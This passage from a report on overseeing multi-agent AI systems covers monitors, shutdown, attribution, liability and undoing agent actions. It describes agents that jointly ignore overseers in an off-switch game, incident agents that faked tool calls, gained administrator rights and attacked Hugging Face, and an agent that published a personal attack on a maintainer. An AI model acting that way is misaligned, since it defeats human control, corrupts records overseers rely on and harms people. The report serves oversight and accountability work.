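The monitor may also share the agents' faults. Suppose the agents make 1,000 harmful mistakes a day. If the monitor runs on an unrelated model and misses a tenth of them, 100 get through. If it runs on the agents' model, and misses half of the mistakes for the same reason the agents made them and a tenth of the rest, 550 get through. Anderson argues that monitors should always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from different families.

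It may be hard to find an AI monitor that doesn't make the same mistakes as the agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The research on AI judges also found that leading models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. A simple rule, such as an alarm that sounds when agents make more than twice the usual number of payments in an hour, would not repeat the agents' misreading of an invoice. But a rule can detect only problems that someone anticipated, so it works best alongside an AI monitor.

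### When each agent would accept a stop but the group would not

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group of agents may not be corrigible even if every agent in it is.

In the off-switch game, a model that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, an agent can act at once, wait for a person's decision, or switch itself off. The agent doesn't know whether the action will benefit the person, but the person does. Suppose the action is equally likely to gain or lose $100. Acting at once gains nothing on average. Waiting gains $50 on average, because the person will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so the agent has a reason to wait.

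A second agent can remove this reason. An earlier version of the paper describes a hypothetical case in which two countries' agents respond to a threat to undersea cables. The table gives one agent's payoff for each combination of choices. That payoff is always 0 if the agent switches itself off.

| This agent's choice | Other agent acts | Other agent waits | Other agent is off |
|---|---|---|---|
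| Act at once | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Wait for a person | 2 | 6 | 5 |

If the other agent is off, an agent gets 5 for waiting and 4 for acting, so each agent is corrigible by itself. If both wait, each gets 6, and neither has a reason to change. But an agent that expects the other to act should also act, because it would get 3 instead of 2. If both agents expect the other to act, both will ignore their overseers and get 3 each. With these payoffs, a believable promise to wait would solve the problem.

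In the published version, the agents have no good outcome to settle on. A manager oversees two agents, and each agent controls an advertising campaign. The manager knows how much each campaign is worth but sometimes decides wrongly. Agrawal and colleagues prove that an agent whose uncertainty follows a bell curve will wait when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β,

where μ is the value it expects from acting, σ is the standard deviation of its estimate, and β measures how error-prone the manager is. More uncertainty makes the agent readier to wait, and a less reliable manager makes it less ready.

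Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. Both σ and β equal 1, so the limit is 0.5. Each agent would wait if the other were off, because 0.48 is just below the limit.

Running both campaigns splits the budget, so their joint value is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. If the second agent launches its campaign, adding the first campaign changes the total value by 0.4 times the difference between the two campaigns' values. The first agent expects this gain to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. Its uncertainty is smaller too, and the limit falls to 0.16. Since 0.384 is above the limit, the first agent launches without asking, because asking would let the manager choose to run the second campaign alone, which the first agent expects to lose money.

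The second agent reasons the same way, with an expected contribution of 0.576 and a limit of 0.36. Both agents launch, and this is the only pair of choices where neither agent would do better by changing only its own choice.

The problem disappears if the joint value is the sum of the separate values. What one agent adds then doesn't depend on the other, so the group is corrigible whenever its members are. Even a small departure from that sum can break this guarantee. For instance, if the limit is 0.5, an agent that expects 0.4 from its own action would wait, but a bonus of 0.15 when both act raises its expected contribution to 0.55, which is above the limit.

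The proof assumes that the two agents choose at the same moment, can't communicate, and know each other's beliefs, which don't change. It also assumes that the manager is fallible, since an agent has nothing to lose by waiting for a perfect one. The margins in the example are narrow, because waiting alone is worth 0.49 to each agent and acting alone 0.48, but Agrawal and colleagues report finding the same effect with several other ways of combining the agents' actions.

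More importantly, language models may not weigh payoffs like this at all. A model trained to stop when told might stop whatever the other agent does. The result therefore shows that testing agents one at a time can't guarantee a corrigible group, but not how often real groups would resist. The "act" option also lets an agent override the manager's switch. If the software refuses to launch any campaign without approval, the agents can't launch one on their own, whatever they prefer.

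### What an owner has to stop

Software that stops an agent also has to stop everything the agent has started, including background scripts like the two that the agent Ash left running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says that the strongest AI systems can't be shut down by unplugging one machine, because they run across many computers.

An owner who wants to stop agents quickly needs to have several things ready:

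- A current list of running agents, including any that other agents started.
- A list of their scheduled jobs and other triggers, so that a stopped agent doesn't start again half an hour later.
- A record of the programs they launched, which may keep running without the model.
- A list of their credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and access tokens that let them use other services.
- A person with the authority to stop them, and a deputy for nights and holidays.

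Revoking credentials is the best protection if the other lists miss an agent, because that agent still can't make payments with a cancelled key. But if 50 agents share one key, revoking it to stop one stops them all. Revoking credentials also doesn't affect accounts the agents opened for themselves, as some of AISI's agents did. MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, sells a tool that, according to Axios, lets an operator halt one request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

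Subagents can keep running unnoticed after someone stops the agent that launched them, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. The paper recommends recursive shutdown, in which an agent that receives a stop signal passes it to every agent it started. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also lists recursive shutdown among its requirements for corrigibility. A crashed agent can't pass on the signal, so each subagent also needs its own time limit.

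Agents can make stopping harder by trying to help. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), the software engineer Hochstein considers a proposal to let agents handle technical faults first and call a person only when they fail. He expects that agents will one day make a complicated fault worse before a person gets involved. The staff would then have to understand both the original fault and the attempted repairs, perhaps while the agents were still changing things. Although this is a prediction, it is a good reason to freeze the repair agents before investigating.

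### What existing products offer

Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents in their index. Four products that can run autonomously had no documented way to stop them: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, an owner's only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Twelve of the 30 either had no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a usage limit.

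The researchers relied on public information up to the end of 2025 and did not test the products. Some products may have had an undocumented stop button, and others may have added one since. Poor documentation is still a problem in an emergency, because an owner may have only minutes to find the button.

### Who decides, and how quickly

An agent should accept a stop only from people with the authority to order one. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. A submissive agent would be easy to switch off, even for a competitor who emailed it an instruction to stop.

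After the July incident, OpenAI set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It also now requires the staff on duty to pause the activity when its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule's main benefit is that the agents stop while people are unsure. In June, OpenAI's staff looked into an alert and let the run continue. Under the new rule, if the company had classed the alert as severe, staff would have needed to show that it was a false alarm to keep the run going.

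Even in half an hour, the 1,000 agents in the earlier example would take 20,000 actions, and the half hour starts only when the monitoring alerts someone. OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems. That would remove most of the delay between the alert and the shutdown, but a false alarm could then stop useful work before anyone had checked the alarm.

### Agents that belong to several organisations

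No single owner can stop a group of agents that belong to different organisations. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that organisations sharing a marketplace or similar service agree in advance to report incidents to one another and to monitor the whole group. The shared service could respond to trouble by first slowing the agents and then pausing them all. Nobody has that authority on the open internet, so the guidance advises each organisation to treat unfamiliar agents as untrusted and to limit what its own agents can do.

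An owner that stops its own agents should also tell its partners, because their agents might otherwise treat the lack of response as a technical fault and keep retrying. Having a phone number for someone at each partner who can stop that company's agents would probably save more time than better monitoring.

Governments have begun to give similar advice. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) reports that six security agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published guidance on AI agents on 1 May. In a passage that the AI company TinyFish quotes, the agencies tell organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly and to plan for this by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

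### Expiry dates and spending limits

Some limits work even if nobody notices a problem. An expiry date stops an agent or a scheduled job, or disables a credential, unless someone renews it. A forgotten job that runs every 30 minutes could go on for years, but a 30-day expiry limits it to 1,440 runs.

Shorter expiry periods limit the damage more but give staff more work. If each of the 1,000 agents needs renewal every 30 days, staff make about 33 decisions a day and can ask whether each agent is still useful. If renewal is daily, they make 1,000 and will soon approve them without checking. The expiry dates should also differ, or all the agents may stop on the same morning.

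A spending limit caps the loss, however fast the agent works. If each agent has a limit of $50 a day, 1,000 agents with the same fault could still spend $50,000 in a day, so the owner also needs a limit for the whole group. Each agent still needs its own limit, because otherwise one runaway agent could use up the group's budget and leave the others unable to work.

The program has to check the limit just before the agent spends money. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a company that lets a purchasing agent spend $20,000 when it meant $10,000. The company corrects the figure during several days of negotiation, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and closes a deal above the new one. With a shared budget, the program should also reserve the money during the check. Otherwise two agents can both see the last $100 and both spend it.

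An agent can delete a customer list or send hundreds of unwanted emails while spending almost no money, so an owner may need limits on deletions and messages as well as on spending.

### The cost of stopping useful work

Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused AI training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI called the cost significant but gave no figure. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

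Pausing agents is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents exceeds the value of the work it interrupts. Suppose an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, like those from the monitor described earlier, and a pause would prevent $10,000 of damage if it is. The expected benefit is $100. If an hour's pause costs $2 per agent in lost work, pausing the suspect agent is worthwhile, but pausing all 1,000 would cost $2,000. An owner who can only pause all the agents at once therefore has good reason to ignore most alarms, including some real ones.

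If the fault may have spread, pausing one agent does little, and the possible damage may be large enough to justify stopping them all. As with a trading halt, the pause helps only if somebody deals with the cause before the agents resume. The owner should also restart them a few at a time, because 1,000 agents returning at once to a day's unfinished work could overload the services they use.

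## Tracing harm to an agent and to a responsible person

Staff can't restart agents safely until they know what went wrong, and anyone who lost money will want to know who should pay. Attribution means finding out which action caused the harm and which agent took it, then deciding which person or organisation is responsible. A shop may have an exact record of the order that bought all its stock but not know who owns the agent that placed it. Or it may know the owner, but the owner blames the company that supplied the model.

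### Why a log may not show the cause

The usual test of a cause, in law and daily life, is whether the harm would have happened without it. Suppose a web service fails when it receives more than 1,000 requests a second. Three agents with different owners use it at once, and it fails.

| Requests a second from each agent | Total | Total without any one agent | What the test implies |
|---|---|---|---|
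| 400 | 1,200 | 800 (service survives) | all three agents caused the failure |
| 600 | 1,800 | 1,200 (service fails) | no agent caused it |
| 1,100 | 3,300 | 2,200 (service fails) | no agent caused it |

In the last row, any one of the agents would have brought the service down alone. The service's log looks much the same in all three cases, with three busy agents followed by a failure. It doesn't show what would have happened with only two.

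The test has a different problem when traffic is uneven. Suppose the agents send 900, 200 and 200 requests. Removing the first agent would have prevented the failure, but removing either one of the others would not. Under the test, only the first agent is to blame, even though it would have done no harm by itself. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the blame more fairly. It is calculated by adding the agents one at a time in every possible order and counting how often each agent's arrival causes the failure. The first agent's arrival does so in four of the six orders and each of the others' in one, so their shares are two thirds, one sixth and one sixth. But the method requires knowing what the service would have done with every combination of agents, and 20 agents have more than a million combinations.

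Agents that work in sequence are just as hard to judge. Suppose one agent misreads an invoice, a second approves the wrong amount and a third pays it. A correct action by any of the three would have prevented the loss. Someone reading the log might blame the first agent because it made the original mistake, or the third because it sent the money.

### Asking a model to find the mistake

Logs are often too long for people to read, so developers give them to a language model and ask which step went wrong. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tested this on failures from 127 multi-agent systems. It defined the decisive error as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time, but the right step only 14.2% of the time. *AgenTracer* reported that the accuracy of leading reasoning models was generally below 10%. Newer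 models have since replaced those tested in both studies.

The low scores may also be partly due to how the benchmark posed the question. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure often has several defensible causes, and that models scored so poorly mainly because benchmarks accepted only one. In the invoice example, Who&When's definition selects the misreading as the cause. A model that named the careless approval would be marked wrong, although correcting the approval would also have saved the money. If several errors were each enough to cause the failure, correcting only one would not have prevented it, so the definition would not identify any of them as the cause.

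Early mistakes are also hard to find because they may do no visible damage at first. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) gives the example of an agent that divides up a task badly, a problem that shows only when later steps fail.

*Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor, avoids disputes about what caused a failure by planting the errors. Its researchers replayed successful runs up to some point, inserted an error and let the runs continue. They kept only the errors that turned success into failure, according to *ReCast* (2026). This gave them 12,326 failed runs, each with a known cause.

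Planted errors can leave clues that real ones don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined a part of the benchmark in which an agent plays text games, and found that the point where the agent's reasoning stopped revealed the faulty step. Small models trained on these examples scored at least 99.7%, 41 points better than GPT-4.1. When the researchers added relevant reasoning after the faulty step, the scores fell by 31 to 99 points. The models had evidently learned to find the clue, which would not help with a real accident.

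### Running the events again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence just by reading a finished log. Their criticism extends to Cemri and colleagues' classification of team failures, which relied on finished logs.

They instead propose an experiment in which an investigator restores the system to a saved state from the middle of the run, changes only the suspected cause in what the agent sees, and lets the agent continue. In the invoice example, the investigator could restore the state before the approval and replace the misread amount with the correct one. If the agents then pay the right amount, the misreading mattered. The investigator should usually run each version several times, because a model may act differently on each run.

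Experiments like this can measure how much one agent's work harms the next agent's. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a study in which coding agents fixed a series of bugs in one program. The agents fixed 58.9% when researchers reset the program to a correct state before each bug, but only 36.5% when the agents had to build on earlier repairs. The researchers attributed 48% of the later failures to what the agents inherited.

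A restored copy of a system can behave differently from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random. Five copies restored from the same state always behaved identically if they started from the same random seed. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have missed these differences. They arose because the saved file left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

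This test used a fixed program instead of a language model, and the final score was the same in every case. It therefore shows that a reconstruction can be wrong without anyone noticing, but not that the error would lead to the wrong verdict.

Investigators can't rerun most events outside a laboratory, because they can't recreate the earlier state of other owners' agents, prices and the people who answered emails.

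### How METR and Redwood investigated

The inquiry into the July 2026 incident shows how much work attribution takes even when one company holds nearly all the records. Two METR staff and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. Agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries, and reassembling the entries gave about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages.

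The investigators then traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them. To test whether they had the right transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked the method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

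Three people couldn't have read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which METR says ran to millions of tokens. If the average was two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one transcript would take 100 hours to read, and all of them would take one person 65 working years. METR therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free.

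These analysis agents were unreliable. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described an attempt to slip malicious code into a private Hugging Face project but didn't make clear that the attempt was malicious and deceptive. The people had trouble catching such errors because the analysis ran to over a thousand pages.

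GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident it analyzed. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis, but is not confident that it would have detected them. A second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check.

The agents under investigation could also have altered the evidence. In around 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked tool calls, so the record showed one command when the agent had run another. The fakes that METR found were small tests and easy to spot. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over computers running the service that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents changed much, but can't rule it out. One precaution is to store records where the agents can't reach them.

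OpenAI set limits too. The agreed scope covered seven questions and left out how the behaviour arose in training and how well the company's safeguards worked. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it let METR quote only 30 excerpts from the agents' reasoning word for word, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR says its report notes any other removal that was important to its conclusions.

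METR also acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. It stands by its findings, and OpenAI twice invited the team back to look at more data. But investigators who depend on an invitation will always have this worry, which a legal right of access for serious incidents would remove.

### An attack by an agent whose owner nobody knew

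Unlike in the Hugging Face attack, people may not know whose agent caused the harm. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered a code change to matplotlib, a free charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires a person who understands the code to be involved. The agent then published a 1,100-word post attacking his character. When Shambaugh described the episode on his blog in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), nobody knew who owned the agent.

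With a reader's help, Shambaugh compiled the agent's public activity on GitHub. A later post on The Shamblog reports that the agent worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was running unattended, but it doesn't show who the owner was or whether the owner had told the agent at the start to hit back at critics. Shambaugh also plotted the activity by time of day, but the agent was often replying to people, so the plot probably showed when Americans were awake.

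The owner came forward anonymously a few days later. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the owner called the project a "social experiment" and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand. The agent used scheduled jobs to look for code to improve, with little guidance. The owner had switched between several providers' models so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

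The agent's instructions did not tell it to attack anyone, but they told it to have strong opinions, not to stand down and to push back when necessary. They also invited the agent to rewrite them. Shambaugh believes the owner's claim that the post was unplanned. But the owner left the agent running for six days after the post appeared. This is easier to criticise than the original instructions because the harm was public by then.

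Ars Technica, a technology news site, made a second mistake in the same affair when it covered the story with quotations that Shambaugh had never said. Shambaugh suspected that AI had made them up, and the site soon confirmed this. It withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised. AI had produced false statements about Shambaugh in both cases, but this time readers knew whom to complain to.

### Identifiers and activity records

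In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues propose making agents easier to trace with agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Their *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that much of this has to exist outside the agents, in shared systems that link actions to agents and to the people responsible for them.

An identifier could work like a car's number plate, which anyone can read but only certain authorities can match to a name:

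1. The owner proves their identity to a registrar, such as the provider, a bank or a public body.
2. The registrar issues the agent a cryptographic key.
3. The agent uses the key to sign its requests to other services, which store the signature with the time and the action.
4. If the agent causes harm, the victim takes the stored record to the registrar, which names the owner if the law allows it.

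The registrar's check on the owner is essential. In the July incident, the agents' signatures didn't link them to a responsible person. Even with a registrar, a signature proves only that somebody used the key, not that the owner wanted the action or that the key hadn't been stolen.

An owner who wants to stay hidden could avoid registration by running a freely available model at home. Services would therefore have to refuse or restrict unsigned agents, which requires telling agents from people. This is difficult when an agent works through a person's own browser and account. Amazon has accused the AI company Perplexity of letting a shopping agent work this way without identifying itself as an agent.

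The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The same month, it published a concept paper on how organisations can identify their agents and control what they may do. Common standards would let one service check another's identifiers, but they would not require owners such as MJ Rathbun's to register.

The records used to identify who is responsible for an agent's actions can put people's privacy at risk. The company whose 1,000 agents take 960,000 actions a day would generate about 350 million records a year. If the agents handle people's errands, the records could include medical appointments, private messages and purchases. Deleting records after 30 days would limit what a leak could expose. But in the July incident, a 30-day limit would have erased the first month's records before OpenAI knew of the break-in.

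Another compromise is to give an agent a different identifier for each service and let only the registrar link them. A shop and a clinic then can't combine what they know about one customer. But if an agent sends a little spam through each of 50 services, each service sees only its own small share. Whoever runs the register also gains the power to decide who may use agents. Chan and colleagues discuss this concentration of power as well as privacy. It would be reasonable to require identifiers only for agents that spend money, publish or contact strangers, and not for those that only sort their owner's files.

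### Who could answer for the harm

Even when we know whose agent caused the harm, several people or companies might be held responsible for it. The agent's owner and user are often the same person, but when a shop's agent serves a customer, the shop is the owner and the customer is the user.

| Candidate | What they control | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | instructions, permissions and whether the agent keeps running | did not ask for the action or foresee it |
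| User | the request that started the work | could not see the agent's instructions |
| Provider | how the model was trained and what it refuses | did not know what the owner would connect it to |
| Tool maker | default settings and built-in limits | the same software is safe when people use it properly |

Each defence may be partly true. MJ Rathbun's owner told it not to stand down, OpenClaw's default settings encouraged it to edit its own instructions, and a provider's model wrote the attack. Writing about government officials in 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that no one seems responsible for the result.

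It is usually best to start with the owner, because only the owner can see the agent's whole job and switch it off. The provider can better prevent harm that the same model causes for thousands of owners, because the owners can't retrain it.

### What courts and lawmakers have decided

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity led to an early appeal ruling on responsibility for agents. On 4 August 2026, the federal appeals court for the western United States lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's agent off Amazon's site. Amazon had relied on federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court found that the user, rather than Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers with the agent's help.

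The agent sent pictures of the user's screen to Perplexity, which sent back directions, and only the user's computer communicated with Amazon. The court indicated that the answer could differ for a more autonomous agent or one that contacts a website directly. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court called the agent "a tool, not a person" and noted that there was almost no earlier case law on responsibility for agents. The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. The ruling is also preliminary, since it concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win.

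If the company isn't responsible, the user may be. In a comment on the same article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's customers. Users can hardly check what a company's servers tell their browsers to do, so holding them responsible instead might protect companies and burden the people least able to prevent the harm.

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. The law doesn't make them automatically liable, because they can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault.

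A lawsuit over the July incident will test this. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, calling it "responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The suit combines AB 316 with the Californian hacking law that Amazon had used, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI says the claim is completely without merit.

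The nonprofit has one advantage over Amazon, because OpenAI owned, provided and used the agents itself, with no customer involved. But the hacking law covers someone who "knowingly" accesses a computer or causes access to it. AB 316 prevents OpenAI from blaming the agents' autonomy, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. This may be why the nonprofit also alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI's staff had seen warnings in May and June, though not of an attack on Hugging Face.

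California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*).

The European Union's revised product liability directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

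The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover companies' losses or purely financial ones. It would therefore help someone whose agent wiped their family photographs, but not Hugging Face after the break-in or Shambaugh after the attack on his reputation.

### Strict liability or fault

A fault rule makes people pay for harm they cause only if they were careless, while strict liability makes them pay even if they were careful.

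Suppose an agent earns its owner $120 a month and has a 2% chance each month of doing $10,000 of damage to somebody else. A $50 safeguard would halve that chance, preventing $100 of expected damage, so a court would probably call an owner careless for leaving it out. Under either rule, an owner who runs the agent should buy the safeguard.

Even with the safeguard, the agent causes an average of $100 of damage a month. Under a fault rule, the careful owner doesn't pay for that damage and earns $70 a month, although the agent costs society $30 more than it earns. Under strict liability, the owner would have to pay the $100 and would lose $30 a month, so they switch the agent off. Strict liability therefore discourages people from running agents that do more harm than good, while a fault rule often doesn't.

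Strict liability can also stop useful agents. If this agent also improved free software in ways worth $60 a month to other people, society would gain $30 by keeping it, but the owner would still switch it off. The rule also has little effect on an owner who can't pay. Compulsory insurance would help, but insurers have little experience with agents on which to base a price.

A fault rule is fairer to an owner who took every sensible precaution, but the victim has to prove what a careful owner would have done, usually with records that the owner or provider holds. In practice, the two rules may differ less than they seem to. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may treat an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. An owner would then struggle to show that an accident was nobody's fault.

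### When several owners' agents interact

Suppose the web service lost $90,000 when it failed, and each of the three agents had been sending it 400 requests a second. Under a fault rule, each owner can reasonably argue that their agent's requests would have been harmless on their own. If the court agrees and finds that nobody was careless, the service bears the whole loss.

Strict liability gives the service someone to claim from, but the service still has to prove causation. If each agent had sent 1,100 requests, every owner could argue that the service would have failed even without their agent's requests. American courts have generally rejected this argument when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. The same reasoning should apply to agents.

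A court must then divide the $90,000 loss among the three owners. If each owner is liable only for a share, each owes $30,000, and the service loses $30,000 for every owner it can't find. Under joint and several liability, the service can claim the full $90,000 from any one of them. If one owner is anonymous, the other two end up paying $45,000 each. The EU directive applies joint and several liability when several companies are liable for the same damage. This protects victims well, but it could be very unfair if 700 agents contributed and the court could identify only one owner.

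California's Supreme Court found another solution in 1980, when women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken couldn't tell which company had made it. The court let them claim damages from manufacturers in proportion to each one's market share. A court could similarly divide the cost of an overload in proportion to the number of requests each agent sent, which the service's log records. For agents that sent 900, 200 and 200 requests, the shares would be 69%, 15% and 15%, close to those from the game-theory method.

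Splitting the loss among owners weakens each one's reason to prevent the harm. In the case with 400 requests each, a $40,000 safeguard on any one agent would have avoided the $90,000 loss. But an owner who expects to pay only a third of the loss would save just $30,000, so none of them buys the safeguard. The service could probably have prevented the failure more cheaply by limiting total requests. This is a good reason to make the operator of a shared service or marketplace bear part of the loss if it had no such limit.

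None of these rules helps if the victim can't find an owner. Lopez (2026), founder of the AI Rights Institute, argues in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* that corporate liability doesn't cover agents with no owner, and calls for an AI credit system. Such agents may be rarer than the argument suggests, because somebody set each of them up and most need a computer and a model that someone pays for. The hosting company or the model provider can therefore usually cut an agent off, even if a court never identifies who started it.

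## Undoing what agents have done

Cutting an agent off stops it from doing more, but the payments, orders and emails it has already sent remain. Whether anyone can undo them depends on the kind of action and on what other people and agents have done since.

### Restoring and compensating

If an agent overwrites a file and the owner has a backup, the owner can restore exactly what was there before. Nobody can erase a payment, but the recipient can send the money back. This is a compensating action, a new action that makes up for an earlier one. The money may arrive a week late and minus a fee. If an agent emails a secret to a stranger, neither remedy works, because the stranger may already have read it.

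An action that is easy to undo in one situation can be impossible to undo in another. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. An edit to a private price list could meet all three conditions, but the same edit on a public website might fail the third within minutes.

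Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use and found that 333 change nothing. They rated 115 of the other 203 (57%) as irreversible and only 31 as exactly restorable. Anthropic found that a much smaller share of tool calls, about 0.8%, appeared irreversible, but Waghmare and Sufi counted each tool once, however rarely agents use it. The ratings are also rough. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and most of the rest moved towards "harder to undo".

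### Why going back to an old copy can destroy newer work

The usual method of compensation comes from database research. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem considered long tasks with many steps. Locking all the data until the task finished would hold up everyone else, so they let each step take effect immediately and paired it with a compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, then the second, then the first.

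One of their examples is an airline booking. Suppose a flight has 40 bookings and an agent adds one, making 41. Ten other people then book, and the agent's owner cancels. Restoring the saved figure of 40 would lose the ten later bookings. A compensating step instead subtracts one from the current figure of 51, which correctly gives 50.

Waghmare and Sufi found the same problem with files. In eight tests, somebody else edited a file after the agent had, and restoring the saved copy erased the later work every time. Software that removed only the agent's change kept the later work in the four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When the edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged so that a person could decide what to do.

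In a database test, undoing the agent's work also deleted a row that had arrived later. The database then matched its original state exactly, so an owner who compared the two would have concluded that the recovery had worked. After a recovery, an owner therefore has to check both that the mistake is gone and that later work is still there. The researchers chose small, artificial cases to look for such problems, so the tests don't show how often they occur.

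### Why one agent's return can force others back

Restoring one program can also make it inconsistent with others. The computer scientist Brian Randell described this in a 1975 paper on making software tolerate faults.

Suppose agents A and B save copies of their state from time to time. A fails at 10:30 and returns to its copy from 10:00. But A had sent B a message at 10:10, and B's latest copy, from 10:20, includes that message. B now has a message that A, as restored, never sent, so B has to return to its previous copy, from 9:40. But B had sent A a message at 9:50, and A's 10:00 copy includes it, so A must go back further, which may force B back again. Randell called this the domino effect, and in the worst case it takes every agent back to the beginning.

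Programs under common control can avoid the problem by coordinating when they save their state. This is hard when the agents belong to unconnected owners, who usually can't restore one another's agents. Each owner has to take new actions to offset the unwanted effects instead.

Suppose agent A, which buys parts for a furniture maker, orders 1,000 steel brackets in the wrong size. Agent B, at the bracket factory, buys $6,000 worth of steel, and the factory cuts it. Agent C, at a haulage firm, then sends a lorry to deliver the brackets.

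| When A's owner notices | What putting it right involves | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before B reads the order | A cancels | $0 |
| After B buys the steel | The steel supplier takes it back for a 15% fee | $900 |
| After C delivers | The steel fetches $1,000 as scrap, and the lorry trips out and back cost $400 each | $5,800 |

After delivery, the owners should undo the steps in reverse order, as in a saga. C's firm returns the brackets, the factory scraps them, and the furniture maker gets a refund minus the costs. If the factory refunded the order first, the furniture maker would have less reason to help return the brackets. A different owner must agree to each step, and the factory can fairly argue that B did nothing wrong by filling a valid order.

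Restoring only A could make matters worse. An agent's own memory is the easy part to restore because it is only data, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out. But if A's memory returns to the moment before the order, A will see that the workshop is short of brackets and may order them again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that researchers who tested five agent frameworks have shown that returning to a saved state can cause a double payment. The restored agent therefore needs a separate record of what it has already done to the outside world.

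### How delay multiplies the work

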